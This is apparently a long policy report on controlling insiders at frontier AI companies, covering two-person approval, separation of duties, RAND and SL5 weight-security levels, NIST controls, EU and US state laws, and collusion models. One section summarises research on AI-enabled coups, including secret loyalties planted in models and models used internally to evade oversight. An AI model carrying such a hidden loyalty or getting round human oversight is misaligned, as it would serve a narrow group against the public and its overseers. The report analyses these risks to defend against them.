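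A reviewer who can only comment has less influence than one whose consent the company needs. When Claude criticised the later assessment, Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that two would have deserved more detail if there had been time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic published the assessment anyway. Claude also disclosed in its comments that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk level. The documents do not show whether anyone outside the group of executives could have changed the outcome.

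Outside reviewers could in principle be much more independent. Google used several for its Gemini 3 model, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. Anthropic bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company from its formal external reviews, and since April 2026 it has needed the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. It must hold such a review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out important information. The reviewers can publish their disagreement, but the policy does not let them block a release.

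### The argument about power at the top

Most controls in this section protect a company from its employees, but some researchers worry more about the people who run it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in the Apollo Research report *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the greatest danger may come from models that a company uses itself and never releases.

The argument is that a developer has its newest model before anyone else does and can use it to speed up its own research, which produces a better model, which speeds up the research further. As its lead grows, the company may gain more from keeping the model to itself than from selling it. Outsiders then know less and less about what the company can do. A few people with privileged access could build up economic and political power without anyone noticing in time to respond.

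Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, develop the political side of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). Somebody who wanted to seize power in the past needed soldiers, officials and technicians, and enough of them could refuse. AI systems that did their jobs would remove that obstacle. The Forethought researchers discuss three ways this could happen:

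- A leader replaces much of the workforce with AI systems that obey her alone.
- Someone trains a secret loyalty into a model, and a government or army later adopts it.
- A small group has exclusive access to capabilities, such as hacking or weapons design, that nobody else can match.

A secret loyalty is a problem of change control because the person who plants it has to alter the training data or the weights and get the altered model past the testers. The other two dangers need no unauthorised change. An executive could misuse a model without breaking her company's rules, because they do not restrict her.

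Both arguments depend on how far a company's internal models are ahead of everyone else's. If competitors are three months behind, exclusive access is worth much less than if they are three years behind. Stix and colleagues found no public evidence on whether companies apply little scrutiny to the models they use internally.

They propose that a company give staff different levels of access to its strongest internal models, depending on what they need. An Internal Deployment Team would monitor how people use the models, and a separate Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise decisions to deploy them. The company would also tell selected employees and government agencies what the models can do. This could restrain a chief executive only if she cannot dismiss the board's members at will.

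The Forethought researchers put more weight on giving several independent institutions access to powerful AI capabilities, so that no group has them alone. They also want developers to check models for secret loyalties and train them to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks.

Giving many people access to a powerful model conflicts with ordinary security advice. If a company cuts the number of people who can use the model from 500 to 5, it makes theft harder but gives the remaining five more power. A company can ease the conflict by letting very few people copy or alter the weights, letting many more use the model through a monitored interface, and having people outside the chief executive's control read the logs.

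Companies have moved some way towards these proposals since April 2025. Anthropic's risk reports must now cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, including any model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If the company started using such a model between reports, the next report must discuss how it made that decision. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind would extend its safety reviews to large internal uses of models that are very good at AI research. But Google still requires its measures against misuse only for external releases. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. None of these rules is mainly about a chief executive who misuses a model that works as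 intended. Anthropic recommends industry-wide controls on chief executives, but has not committed to adopting them alone.

### Rewriting the rules and acting in an emergency

Release rules constrain executives less if those executives can change them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy that governs their release decisions. The board must approve the changes and consult the Trust, but the Trust's approval isn't required. Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. At OpenAI, the legal department runs the process for changing the governance framework. Material changes go to the board's safety committee "for oversight", which may not mean that the committee has to approve them.

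A company can change its rules often without weakening them. One 2026 version of Anthropic's rules gave the Trust the power to demand an external review. An executive who changes a rule openly also faces criticism that she would avoid by breaking it in secret. When OpenAI loosened its release rules in April 2025, safety experts were publicly arguing about the change within a day, according to Fortune.

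Publishing a policy change helps most if the company does it before acting on the change. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect. OpenAI allows itself to wait up to 30 days after a change to its governance framework before publishing it, which is long enough to release a model under a rule that nobody outside the company has read. Requiring notice before a change takes effect would improve this with little effort.

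Technical controls also make it harder for an executive to act alone. A server that rejects unapproved files will reject the chief executive's too. She can order engineers to change the server, but they would be aware of what they were doing, and one might refuse or tell the board. This protection would weaken if she could give the same order to AI agents that always obeyed her.

The other objection is that divided authority is slow. If a live model starts giving users dangerous instructions, the company should not have to wait for a committee. The simplest answer is to let any engineer on call withdraw a model or go back to the last approved version, while still requiring several people to install a new one. OpenAI's board committee can similarly delay a release but is not described as able to order one.

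Stopping a model can harm customers who depend on it, and the previous version may have the same fault, so someone may have to install a repair quickly. But many repairs are not that urgent. When someone finds a new way around Claude's safeguards, Anthropic aims to strengthen its filters within days to weeks, so waiting an hour for a second approval would make little difference. For the few repairs that cannot wait an hour, an emergency override like Google's lets one person act first and explain afterwards.

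An emergency override can become the easiest way around the rules, which gives a person seeking power a reason to declare an emergency. A company can limit this danger by making each override expire quickly and assigning its review to someone who does not report to the person who used it. For emergencies too large for one company, Stix and colleagues want developers and governments to agree on procedures before anyone has an emergency to exploit.

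## What expert surveys, security standards and laws ask for

AI companies wrote most of their own rules on insiders and can change them. Outside experts, standards bodies and lawmakers have also said what the companies should do, often recommending two-person approval and less often naming separation of duties. Outsiders rarely get to check whether a company practises either.

### What experts agreed on in 2023

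*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts about companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Of the 92 people invited, mostly from AI companies, universities and non-profits, 51 replied. Respondents rated 50 proposed practices from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

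One of the practices was "dual control", under which at least two people would make each critical decision about developing or deploying a model. The examples were putting a model into live use, changing the training data and modifying a live system. The question was optional and 38 people answered it. Twenty strongly agreed, 12 somewhat agreed, two were neutral, one strongly disagreed and three did not know. The average leaves out those three:

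(20 × 2 + 12 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × (−2)) / 35 = 50 / 35 ≈ 1.43

Dual control came 23rd on the list. Publishing the results of internal risk assessments had the same average because it received the same ratings, with one fewer "don't know" answer.

A score of 1.43 is slightly above the average of 1.39 across all practices, so it doesn't show unusually strong support. Only 4.5 percent of all ratings expressed disagreement. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording increased agreement. It is easy to agree that two people should make critical decisions when nobody has said which decisions are critical, who the second person is or how long the work will have to wait.

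The survey shows that few of these experts objected to dual control in 2023, even though about half of them worked at AI companies and would have had to follow the rule. Company staff rated it higher than academics did (1.70 against 1.33), but the groups were too small for the difference to mean much. The survey didn't collect the experts' reasons, and their agreement is not evidence that dual control prevents theft or error.

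Dual control also requires only two-person approval, which two members of the same team could give. When Schuett and colleagues asked what their list had missed, one respondent suggested a practice closer to separation of duties, in which controls stop any single person or group from deploying an advanced system after the company's own governance process has found it potentially harmful or illegal.

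Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society a different question, namely where more work would most improve AI security. Neither dual control nor separation of duties is among the ten areas they rated most important. This may be because most of the ten are things that somebody still has to develop, whereas a company can adopt dual control today. The seventh is a set of protocols for auditing the security of AI companies. Without such protocols, two auditors could examine the same approval system and disagree about whether it works. (Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments, and they disclose that they could benefit from this recommendation.)

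Outside ratings of AI companies are too broad to show whether a company separates duties. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, for example, grades companies on areas such as governance and accountability. A reader cannot learn from a company's grade whether an engineer acting alone could copy the model weights.

### Two controls with blanks to fill in

NIST's catalogue of security controls for US federal agencies has the most exact wording on separation of duties. AI companies generally don't have to follow it, but people who write security standards for AI borrow from it heavily.

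NIST's control on separation of duties, AC-5, has two parts. It tells an organisation to "identify and document" the duties it needs to separate, with a blank for listing them, and then to "define system access authorizations to support separation of duties". If an AI company wrote "training a model and approving its release" in the blank, it would have to set up its accounts so that nobody could do both. But a company could also satisfy the control by listing only "choosing suppliers and paying them", which wouldn't make its models any safer.

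NIST says that AC-5, its control on separation of duties, addresses the abuse of authorised privileges and reduces the harm that people can do without colluding. It also warns that violations can span several systems. Suppose an engineer can add training data in one system and approve new models in another. Each permission looks reasonable to the administrator of that system, and only someone who compares the permissions in both will notice that the engineer can plant a flaw in a model and then approve that model.

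Two-person approval is a separate control, AC-3(2), which NIST calls "dual authorization". The organisation lists certain commands or actions, and its systems must refuse to carry them out until two authorised people approve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reproduces NIST's advice that organisations should consider rotating the duty, so that the same two people do not approve each other's requests for years. It also repeats the advice to consider the risk of requiring a second approval when public safety depends on an immediate response.

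NIST includes separation of duties (control AC-5) in its moderate and high baselines, the default sets of controls for systems where a breach would do serious or severe damage. Dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve an action, is in none of the baselines, so an agency adds it only where it sees a need. AI companies, by contrast, advertise two-person approval for access to model weights but say little about which duties they separate.

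### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights sorts defences by the attacker they should stop. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it adds on insiders and approval |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Least privilege and a record of access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Access for relevant staff only, including the full development team |
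| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No standing access; two people approve changes to sensitive code; several people approve each full copy of the weights |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | No one person or pair can physically reach the weights without further approval |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works with the system alone |

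The largest change for employees comes between SL2 and SL3. RAND doesn't expect an SL2 company to stop insiders, and calls them one of the biggest risks such a company faces. At SL3, no more than 20 people may be able to copy the weights. Another 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 may run their own code on them through a system that limits how much data comes out. Making a full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

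SL3 also requires security staff to review any sensitive action before it happens. This is stricter than asking a coworker, because the reviewer has a different job from the engineer who wants access. RAND acknowledges that the review may cause a significant delay. It also says that nobody should be able to bypass the two-person rule for security code, for example with a "force submit" command.

RAND's SL3 requirements include separation of duties by reference, without using the term. RAND asks companies to implement the measures in SP 800-171, a NIST standard for contractors that handle sensitive government information, and one of its 110 requirements is to "separate the duties of individuals". A company that read only RAND's summary table could easily miss this requirement.

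At SL4, RAND addresses an attacker who has taken over two employees' computers. Such an attacker could propose a change to the code that guards the weights from one computer and approve it from the other while both employees are asleep. RAND therefore asks for at least 24 hours between proposing and accepting such a change, so that others can see it and object. It also wants employees to know whom to contact outside the company, such as the FBI, if they suspect a senior official of giving someone illegitimate access.

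The experts RAND consulted disagreed about much of this. Some said a company could not secure its weights unless it cut the number of people who could access them to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic. They agreed most about SL1 and SL2 and least about the top two levels. RAND offers the levels as guidance and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so there is no official list of the level each company has reached.

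*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) states that in July 2025 no company met RAND's SL3, a security level meant to stop insiders such as disgruntled employees. This is plausible, but companies publish too little for outsiders to confirm it easily. Anthropic had by then introduced its similarly named ASL-3 standard, which isn't meant to stop employees who can request access to the weights.

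### A draft standard for the highest level

RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Its advisers include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Task Force's first draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, covers only measures that companies must start on years ahead, such as secure buildings and specially designed chips.

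The draft copies NIST's control on dual authorisation, which leaves companies to choose which actions need two people. It adds that they should concentrate on operations involving their most capable models and the encryption keys that protect them. For any operation on the weights, at least one of the two people must be a "custodian", an employee with the highest of five sensitivity levels.

These levels apply to jobs rather than files. Level 1 covers ordinary corporate access, and level 5 covers the people who look after the weights. Vetting and monitoring get stricter at each level. The company interviews referees for people at the top two levels. It repeats its checks every 18 months for level 1 staff and every 13 months for level 5 staff. Two authorised people must always be present in the secure rooms, and anyone below level 5 needs an escort.

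Under the custodian rule, a researcher who wants the weights must persuade someone whose job is to protect them, though two custodians on the same team could still approve each other's requests. Thiergart and colleagues think two-person approval is especially important because private companies cannot vet staff as thoroughly as governments can, and so are more likely to hire a spy. They leave open whether companies will need government help with vetting. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5, including work on personnel security.

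The draft has no entry for AC-5, the control for separation of duties. The Task Force probably does not object to the control, since it plans to build the full standard on government baselines that already contain it. But dividing jobs could take longer than the omission suggests, because a company that has let the same engineers train, test and install its models for years may need to hire people before it can split the work.

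It is also unclear who would check compliance. In the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the secure rooms. The Task Force lists as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance. An auditor would object because an officer responsible for building a secure room has a reason to pass it.

### What the laws require

Three laws now apply, or soon will, to companies that build the most advanced AI models. Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. California passed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, with agreed amendments that would bring it close to California's law.

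| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | Voluntary, but supports binding duties | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Insiders and weights | Background checks and limits on who can reach unreleased weights | Publish how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders | Close to California's |
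| Internal governance | Assign oversight, management, monitoring and assurance of risk | Publish how the company makes sure it follows its own framework | Close to California's |
| Separation of duties | Not named, but required in one case | Left to the company | Left to the company |
| Two-person approval | Left to the company | Left to the company | Left to the company |
| Who checks? | The EU's AI Office | The state attorney general | The attorney general and a new state office |

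#### The European Union

The Code comes closest to separation of duties in its rules for executives. A company that signs it must make at least one executive responsible for supporting and monitoring the management of severe risks. That executive must not also run activities that create the risks, such as research or product development, and someone else must assure the board that the process works. A head of research therefore cannot be the only executive monitoring the dangers of her own models. She and the monitoring executive may still report to the same chief executive, so the rule protects less against pressure from the top.

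The Code is more flexible about how companies protect the weights. It lists security measures, but a company may replace one with another that achieves the same objective. A company could decide that background checks and a short list of authorised staff are enough, and never require a second person's approval. It can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, and show the AI Office another way that it meets the Act's requirement for adequate cybersecurity.

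In August 2026, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, gained the power to fine these companies up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that sign the Code send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each covered model. The office can also demand further documents and evaluate models itself. Those documents will describe how approval is supposed to work. To find out whether approvers read the requests, officials would have to ask for the records and have staff with time to read them. *AI Act Documents*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes a call to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200.

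#### California

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights. Each company chooses its own methods but must follow what it publishes. For example, if OpenAI stopped requiring the multi-party approval that its governance framework lists for unreleased weights without changing the framework, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

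This makes voluntary promises more serious, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague. A promise of "appropriate access controls" is much harder to break than a promise of approval by a second team. A company can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI allows itself the same 30 days to publish changes.

The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), developers must assess and manage catastrophic risk from such use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts insider threats and theft of weights among the risks of internal use, so a thorough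 summary would discuss both.

California does not require an independent audit of any of this. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, by contrast, outside auditors examine many listed companies' financial controls. California's attorney general can read the published framework, though the company may remove details from it for security reasons. Beyond that, the state depends on incident reports, its own investigations and employees who come forward. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report inside the company. This could matter for two-person approval, because approvers are the people most likely to know if they or their colleagues are signing without reading.

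RAND suggests a better test at SL3, in which a company gives skilled outside testers an employee's login and lets them try to reach the weights. If they succeed without a second person's consent, the rule requiring that consent has failed, regardless of what the company wrote in its framework. Under SB 53, companies must describe how they use outside assessors, but they do not have to run this test or report the result to the state.

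#### New York

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet. It will give companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The new oversight office will be part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The department's examiners are used to asking who can approve a payment and who can change the records, and they could ask an AI company similar questions. But the Act does not require them to, and the office's first staff may know more about AI than about auditing.

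Both state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The order cannot repeal a state law, so companies must comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

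## Theory of why dividing a task reduces fraud and error

Dividing a task between two people should make fraud less common, because it then takes two dishonest people instead of one, and should let fewer mistakes reach users, because each mistake has to get past both people. This reasoning holds up well in theory if the two people fail independently, but much less well if approvers don't read what they sign, answer to the same manager or take bribes.

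### Two keys and true records

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight principles for designing secure computers. One of them, "separation of privilege", is to prefer a lock that needs two keys to a lock that needs one. If different people, programs or organisations hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. The principle therefore covers an employee who makes a mistake, one who is tricked and one who is dishonest. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to Roger Needham, who had pointed it out in 1973, and gave bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons as existing examples.

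A two-key rule controls whether an action happens, but a company also needs a way to check that its records are true. David Clark and David Wilson addressed this problem in 1987 in a model of how businesses protect their data. The first main part of the model is that staff may change data only through approved programs, called "well-formed transactions", that keep the records consistent with each other. For example, a program that takes $80 from one account must add $80 to another. The second part is separation of duty, which covers facts the programs can't check. A computer can check that an invoice matches an order, but not that the goods arrived. If different people place the order, receive the goods and authorise the payment, a false entry by one of them will probably conflict with what another finds.

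At an AI company, a server can check that a test record has a valid signature and belongs to the right model, but these checks don't show whether the tester ran the test. Only a second person who reruns some of the tests, or at least reads the raw output, can find that out.

### Fixed jobs or case by case

A company can separate the steps of a task by giving each person a fixed job, which computer scientists call static separation. It can also let people do any step they are qualified for, but only one step per item, which is called dynamic separation.

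Nash and Poland, in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), argued that real businesses often need dynamic separation of duties. In their example, clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment. When the clerks fall behind, an idle purchasing officer may enter some invoices, as long as somebody else verifies those. The computer can enforce this by recording on each invoice who did each step and preventing anyone from doing a second step on the same invoice.

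In code review, an engineer who writes one change may usually review another, so a small team can check its own work. But two engineers who regularly review each other's changes can trade favours by approving each other's work without reading it. Static separation makes this harder because engineers who write changes can never approve any, so they have no approval to offer in return.

Static separation can fail when people change jobs. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, describe an employee, Bob, who places an order, loses his permission to order goods and then receives permission to authorise payments. He never holds both permissions at once, yet he can authorise payment for his own order. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company might submit a model on Friday and join the approval team on Monday, while the model is still awaiting approval.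 The company can stop her from approving her own model by cancelling her unfinished requests when she moves, or by keeping a record of who worked on each request.

A weaker rule, which many systems offer as "dynamic separation of duty", only stops a person from using two conflicting roles in the same login session. The person can log out, log back in with the other role and finish the task alone. Li and colleagues conclude that such rules support least privilege but don't enforce separation of duties.

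Rules that are too rigid also fail, because people get round them. Nash and Poland give the example of a lunch break when only one authorised person is in the office. If the rules stop her from continuing, she will borrow a colleague's password. Nash and Poland suggest letting a second person redo an earlier step and take responsibility for it, so that she can do the later one.

### How many people a task should need

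"No one can do it alone" is only the simplest version of the rule. Li and colleagues define a more general one, which is easiest to call a k-person policy. The company lists the permissions that a task needs and chooses a number, k. The policy holds if no group smaller than k has all the permissions between them. In symbols, if P is the list and perms(x) is the set of permissions that person x holds, then for every choice of k − 1 people:

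perms(x₁) ∪ perms(x₂) ∪ … ∪ perms(xₖ₋₁) does not contain all of P

When k = 2, the company only has to make sure that no one person holds the whole list, but when k = 3, it also has to make sure that no two people hold it between them.

Suppose an AI company wants at least three people involved whenever it deploys an altered model. The task needs four permissions, and the company has six roles.

| Role | Change training data | Record test results | Sign the approval | Install the model |
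|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Yes | | | |
| Tester | | Yes | | |
| Approver | | | Yes | |
| Installer | | | | Yes |
| Tools engineer | Yes | Yes | | |
| On-call engineer | | | Yes | Yes |

The company began with the first four roles and banned anyone from holding more than one of them, so a release took four people. It added the other two later for good reasons. Tools engineers repair the software that trainers and testers use, and on-call engineers sometimes have to approve and install a repair at night. But the company never updated the list of banned combinations to cover these two roles.

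One tools engineer and one on-call engineer now hold all four permissions between them. They can train a flaw into a model, record a pass, sign the approval and install the model, so the three-person policy has failed. If the tools engineer also goes on call, she can do all four steps alone.

Banning her from the rota would restore a two-person rule but not the three-person one, because two people with one role each could still act together. To restore the three-person rule, the company has to take permissions away from a role. For example, it could limit on-call engineers to reinstalling models already approved, and bar tools engineers from becoming approvers or installers.

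### How hard it is to check

Li and colleagues proved that checking a k-person policy is "coNP-complete" in general, which means that no known method stays fast for every large company and every k. The difficulty is the same as in set cover, a well-known puzzle in which the player must choose a few of many overlapping sets that together contain everything. Here each set is one employee's permissions. Anyone can quickly confirm that a named group violates the policy, but showing that no such group exists may require searching a vast number of combinations.

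The result matters less for AI companies than it sounds, because the work grows quickly only with k, the number of people the policy requires. In a company with 1,000 employees, a two-person policy requires 1,000 checks, one per employee. A three-person policy requires about 500,000, one per pair, which a computer can do in moments. A six-person policy would require about 8 trillion, but few companies want to require six people for every release. Many employees also have identical permissions, so the computer can check each distinct set of permissions once.

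Companies usually ban people from combining certain roles, as in the example above. A computer can quickly check that nobody breaks a ban. Li and colleagues found that verifying that a set of bans achieves the policy for every possible assignment of roles is much harder, even when the policy requires only two people and each ban covers only two roles. A company with a small k can avoid this problem by rechecking everyone's actual permissions whenever it grants a new one.

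A bigger practical worry is that the model treats permissions as unrelated. In a real company, someone who can edit the installation software may be able to install an AI model without permission to do so, and an administrator who can grant roles can give herself any role she lacks. A check that ignores these powers can approve a company's controls even though one person could bypass them.

### What dividing the task does to the odds

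Suppose 100 employees can each copy the model weights without help, and assume, to keep the arithmetic easy, that each has a 0.1 percent chance of being corrupt in any year, independently of the others. The company could instead require any two of the 100 to act together, or split them into two teams of 50 that each control half the task.

| Arrangement | What a theft needs | Calculation | Chance per year |
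|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can act alone | At least one corrupt employee | 1 − 0.999^100 | 9.5% |
| Any two must act together | At least two corrupt employees | 1 − 0.999^100 − 100 × 0.001 × 0.999^99 | 0.46% |
| Two teams of 50 each hold half | At least one in each team | (1 − 0.999^50)² | 0.24% |

Requiring two people cuts the risk by a factor of about 20. Splitting employees into two teams roughly halves it again, because two corrupt employees have about an even chance of being on the same team, where they can't help each other. This is the simplest argument for separation of duties over two-person approval.

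Dividing a task helps less if corruption is more common. At 1 percent per person, the chance of at least one corrupt employee is 63 percent and the chance of at least one in each team is 16 percent, so dividing the task cuts the risk by a factor of only four. Reducing the number of people with access lowers the risk whether or not the task is divided. If only ten employees have access and each has a 0.1 percent chance of being corrupt, the risk is 1 percent even if any of them can act alone. Splitting those ten into two teams of five would cut it to about 0.0025 percent.

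These figures overstate the risk in one respect, because two corrupt employees may never discover each other. They also leave out the ways one corrupt employee can get what she needs from honest colleagues.

### Approvers who don't read

The easiest of those ways is to wait for an approver who isn't paying attention. Suppose approvers pass 5 percent of requests unread. A corrupt engineer who hides a bad request among her ordinary ones has a 5 percent chance each time. If she tries 20 times, the chance that at least one gets through is:

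1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent

A corrupt employee no longer needs a partner. If any of the 100 employees can make such requests, the yearly chance that one of them is corrupt and succeeds within 20 attempts is about 6 percent. That is closer to the 9.5 percent for a company with no second person than to the 0.24 percent for one with two careful teams.

The calculation assumes that the engineer can keep trying. If the first approver who reads a bad request reports her and she loses her access, her chance of success is 5 percent instead of 64 percent, and the yearly risk to the company falls to about 0.5 percent. A company should therefore care as much about what happens after a refusal as about how carefully approvers read. An approver who sends a strange request back with "please fix" gives her another attempt. A clever engineer will make her bad requests look like honest mistakes, so the company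 also needs to count refusals over time and ask why one person has so many.

### People who fail together

These calculations all multiply one small chance by another, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* gives Jonathan Bendor's example of a car with two separate brake circuits. If each fails one time in ten, both fail one time in a hundred. But if both circuits use the same fluid, a single leak can disable both, so the second circuit adds much less protection.

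Managers can have the same effect as that leak. Suppose ten people have power over both teams of 50, either because both teams report to them or because they administer the approval software. If each has the same 0.1 percent chance of being corrupt, there is a 1 percent chance that at least one is. The total risk rises from 0.24 percent to about 1.2 percent, and most of it now comes from these ten people. Adding another approver below them would hardly reduce it. The company would reduce the risk more by giving the teams different managers and requiring two administrators for any change to the approval software.

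Shared tools can undermine separation of duties even when every employee is honest. If the requesting and approving teams log in through the same system, a hacker who takes it over can make a request and approve it. If testers and approvers rely on the same dashboard and it wrongly shows a pass, both will miss the failure. A company that uses AI models as reviewers faces a similar risk, since the models may make the same mistakes.

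When a second person checks for errors, the main danger is that she sees only what the first person chose to show her. An approver who reads the testers' summary can catch a mistake in their reasoning, but not a test they forgot to run. She is less likely to repeat the testers' mistakes if she looks at some of the raw results herself.

Spies also break the assumption, because they choose whom to recruit. An agency that needs two people will try to recruit two, so the chance of finding a second corrupt employee is no longer 0.1 percent. The political scientist Scott Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that foreign intelligence agencies had obtained classified information about nuclear weapons from insiders at both Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, two American weapons laboratories. He called it a common error to think background checks solve the problem.

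Dividing the task still helps against such an agency, though much less. Suppose each employee it approaches has a 20 percent chance of agreeing and a 30 percent chance of reporting the approach, and otherwise refuses and stays silent. The agency then has a 40 percent chance (0.2 ÷ 0.5) of recruiting someone before anyone reports it. If it needs two people, its chance falls to 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4).

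### Collusion as a deal

Economists treat collusion as a private contract between the person who does a task and the person who checks it. The standard model, from the economist Jean Tirole, has three parties. An "agent" does the work, a "supervisor" watches the agent, and a "principal" relies on them. Wu (2010) restates the model in *A note on hierarchies and bureaucracies*, where the principal can be the owner, a buyer or anyone else the agent's activity affects. In an AI company, the agent could be an engineer, the supervisor could be the person who approves her work, and the principal could be the company or its users.

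In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, published in a journal in 1986), Tirole argued that coalitions can greatly reduce both how hard supervisors work and how much information reaches the top. Earlier formal models of corruption had only a principal and an agent. According to *A theory of informative red tape*, quite a few economists built on Tirole's three-layer model, and some added a fourth layer, which raises the question of who watches the supervisor's supervisor.

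A simplified version of the deal needs three numbers. The engineer gains an amount G if the approver helps her. A share t of any bribe is wasted, because the two have to hide the money and neither can sue if the other cheats. The approver loses L by accepting, counting the risk of dismissal or prison, any reward he gives up by not reporting her, and his own conscience. They can reach a deal only if:

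(1 − t) × G > L

Suppose an engineer can gain $2,000 from a false expense claim, and half of any bribe she pays is wasted. A bribe is then worth at most $1,000 to the approver, so even a small risk of losing his job should deter him. If she can sell stolen model weights for $10 million, the bribe could be worth $5 million to him, and many more people would be tempted. An approval rule that is adequate for expenses may therefore be too weak for weights, even if the same two people operate it.

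The company could offer a large reward to anyone who reports a bribe. It would rarely have to pay, but a reward of $5 million might tempt approvers to invent or provoke bribe offers. In Tirole's model, a supervisor who dislikes risk will also want higher average pay if much of his income depends on whether he happens to find evidence. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) describes the best contract as a compromise between preventing side deals and insuring the supervisor against the bad luck of finding no evidence.

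*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a supervisor who finds something and misreports it from one who takes money in advance to stop looking. An approver who has made the second kind of deal approves requests without reading them, and his employer will find it very hard to tell him from a colleague who is merely busy. In the paper's model, the principal can ignore such deals when monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information. Companies therefore have a reason to make requests short and clear, since an approver who could have understood a request in two minutes has little excuse for missing what was in it.

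*Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) argues that giving middle managers more discretion can prevent collusion between them and the workers below them, provided that the collusion harms the organisation and that the parties do not all have the same information. This supports letting an approver ask unexpected questions or demand an extra test, but it doesn't justify letting her waive the approval rule.

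All of this assumes that people weigh bribes against penalties fairly coolly, and experiments on bribery have tested whether they do.

### When extra people make things worse

Even if two people are safer than one, ten may not be safer than two. Sagan wrote *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) when the US was adding guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argued that extra guards can reduce security in three ways.

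The first is that each new guard might be the one who lets the attackers in. Sagan compared this with adding engines to an aircraft. A spare engine helps if another one stops, but any engine can also catch fire and destroy the plane. He assumed that 40 percent of engine failures are of this catastrophic kind. If each engine has, say, a 10 percent chance of failing, and the plane can fly on one, the chance of losing it with n engines is:

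1 − 0.96^n + 0.06^n

This comes to 10 percent with one engine, 8.2 percent with two, 11.5 percent with three and 15.1 percent with four. Two engines are best, and three are worse than one.

Whether this applies to approvers depends on how the company adds them. If it requires a second approver for each request and gives her no access to the weights, she can do little harm except by refusing. If it adds people to the list of those who may approve, and any one of them is enough, a thief has more chances to find a partner. Under the earlier 0.1 percent assumption, a list of five has a 0.5 percent chance of containing a corrupt approver, and a list of 40 has a 3.9 percent chance. If the approvers can also open the weights themselves, each new approver is another person who could steal them.

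Sagan's second concern is "social shirking", where people take less care because they expect others to do the job. Suppose a single approver reads 90 percent of requests. Two equally careful approvers would leave only 1 percent unread by both. But if each relies on the other and reads only 60 percent, they leave 16 percent unread, which is worse than the 10 percent left by one approver. Adding the second approver increases the share of unread requests if both end up reading less than about 68 percent.

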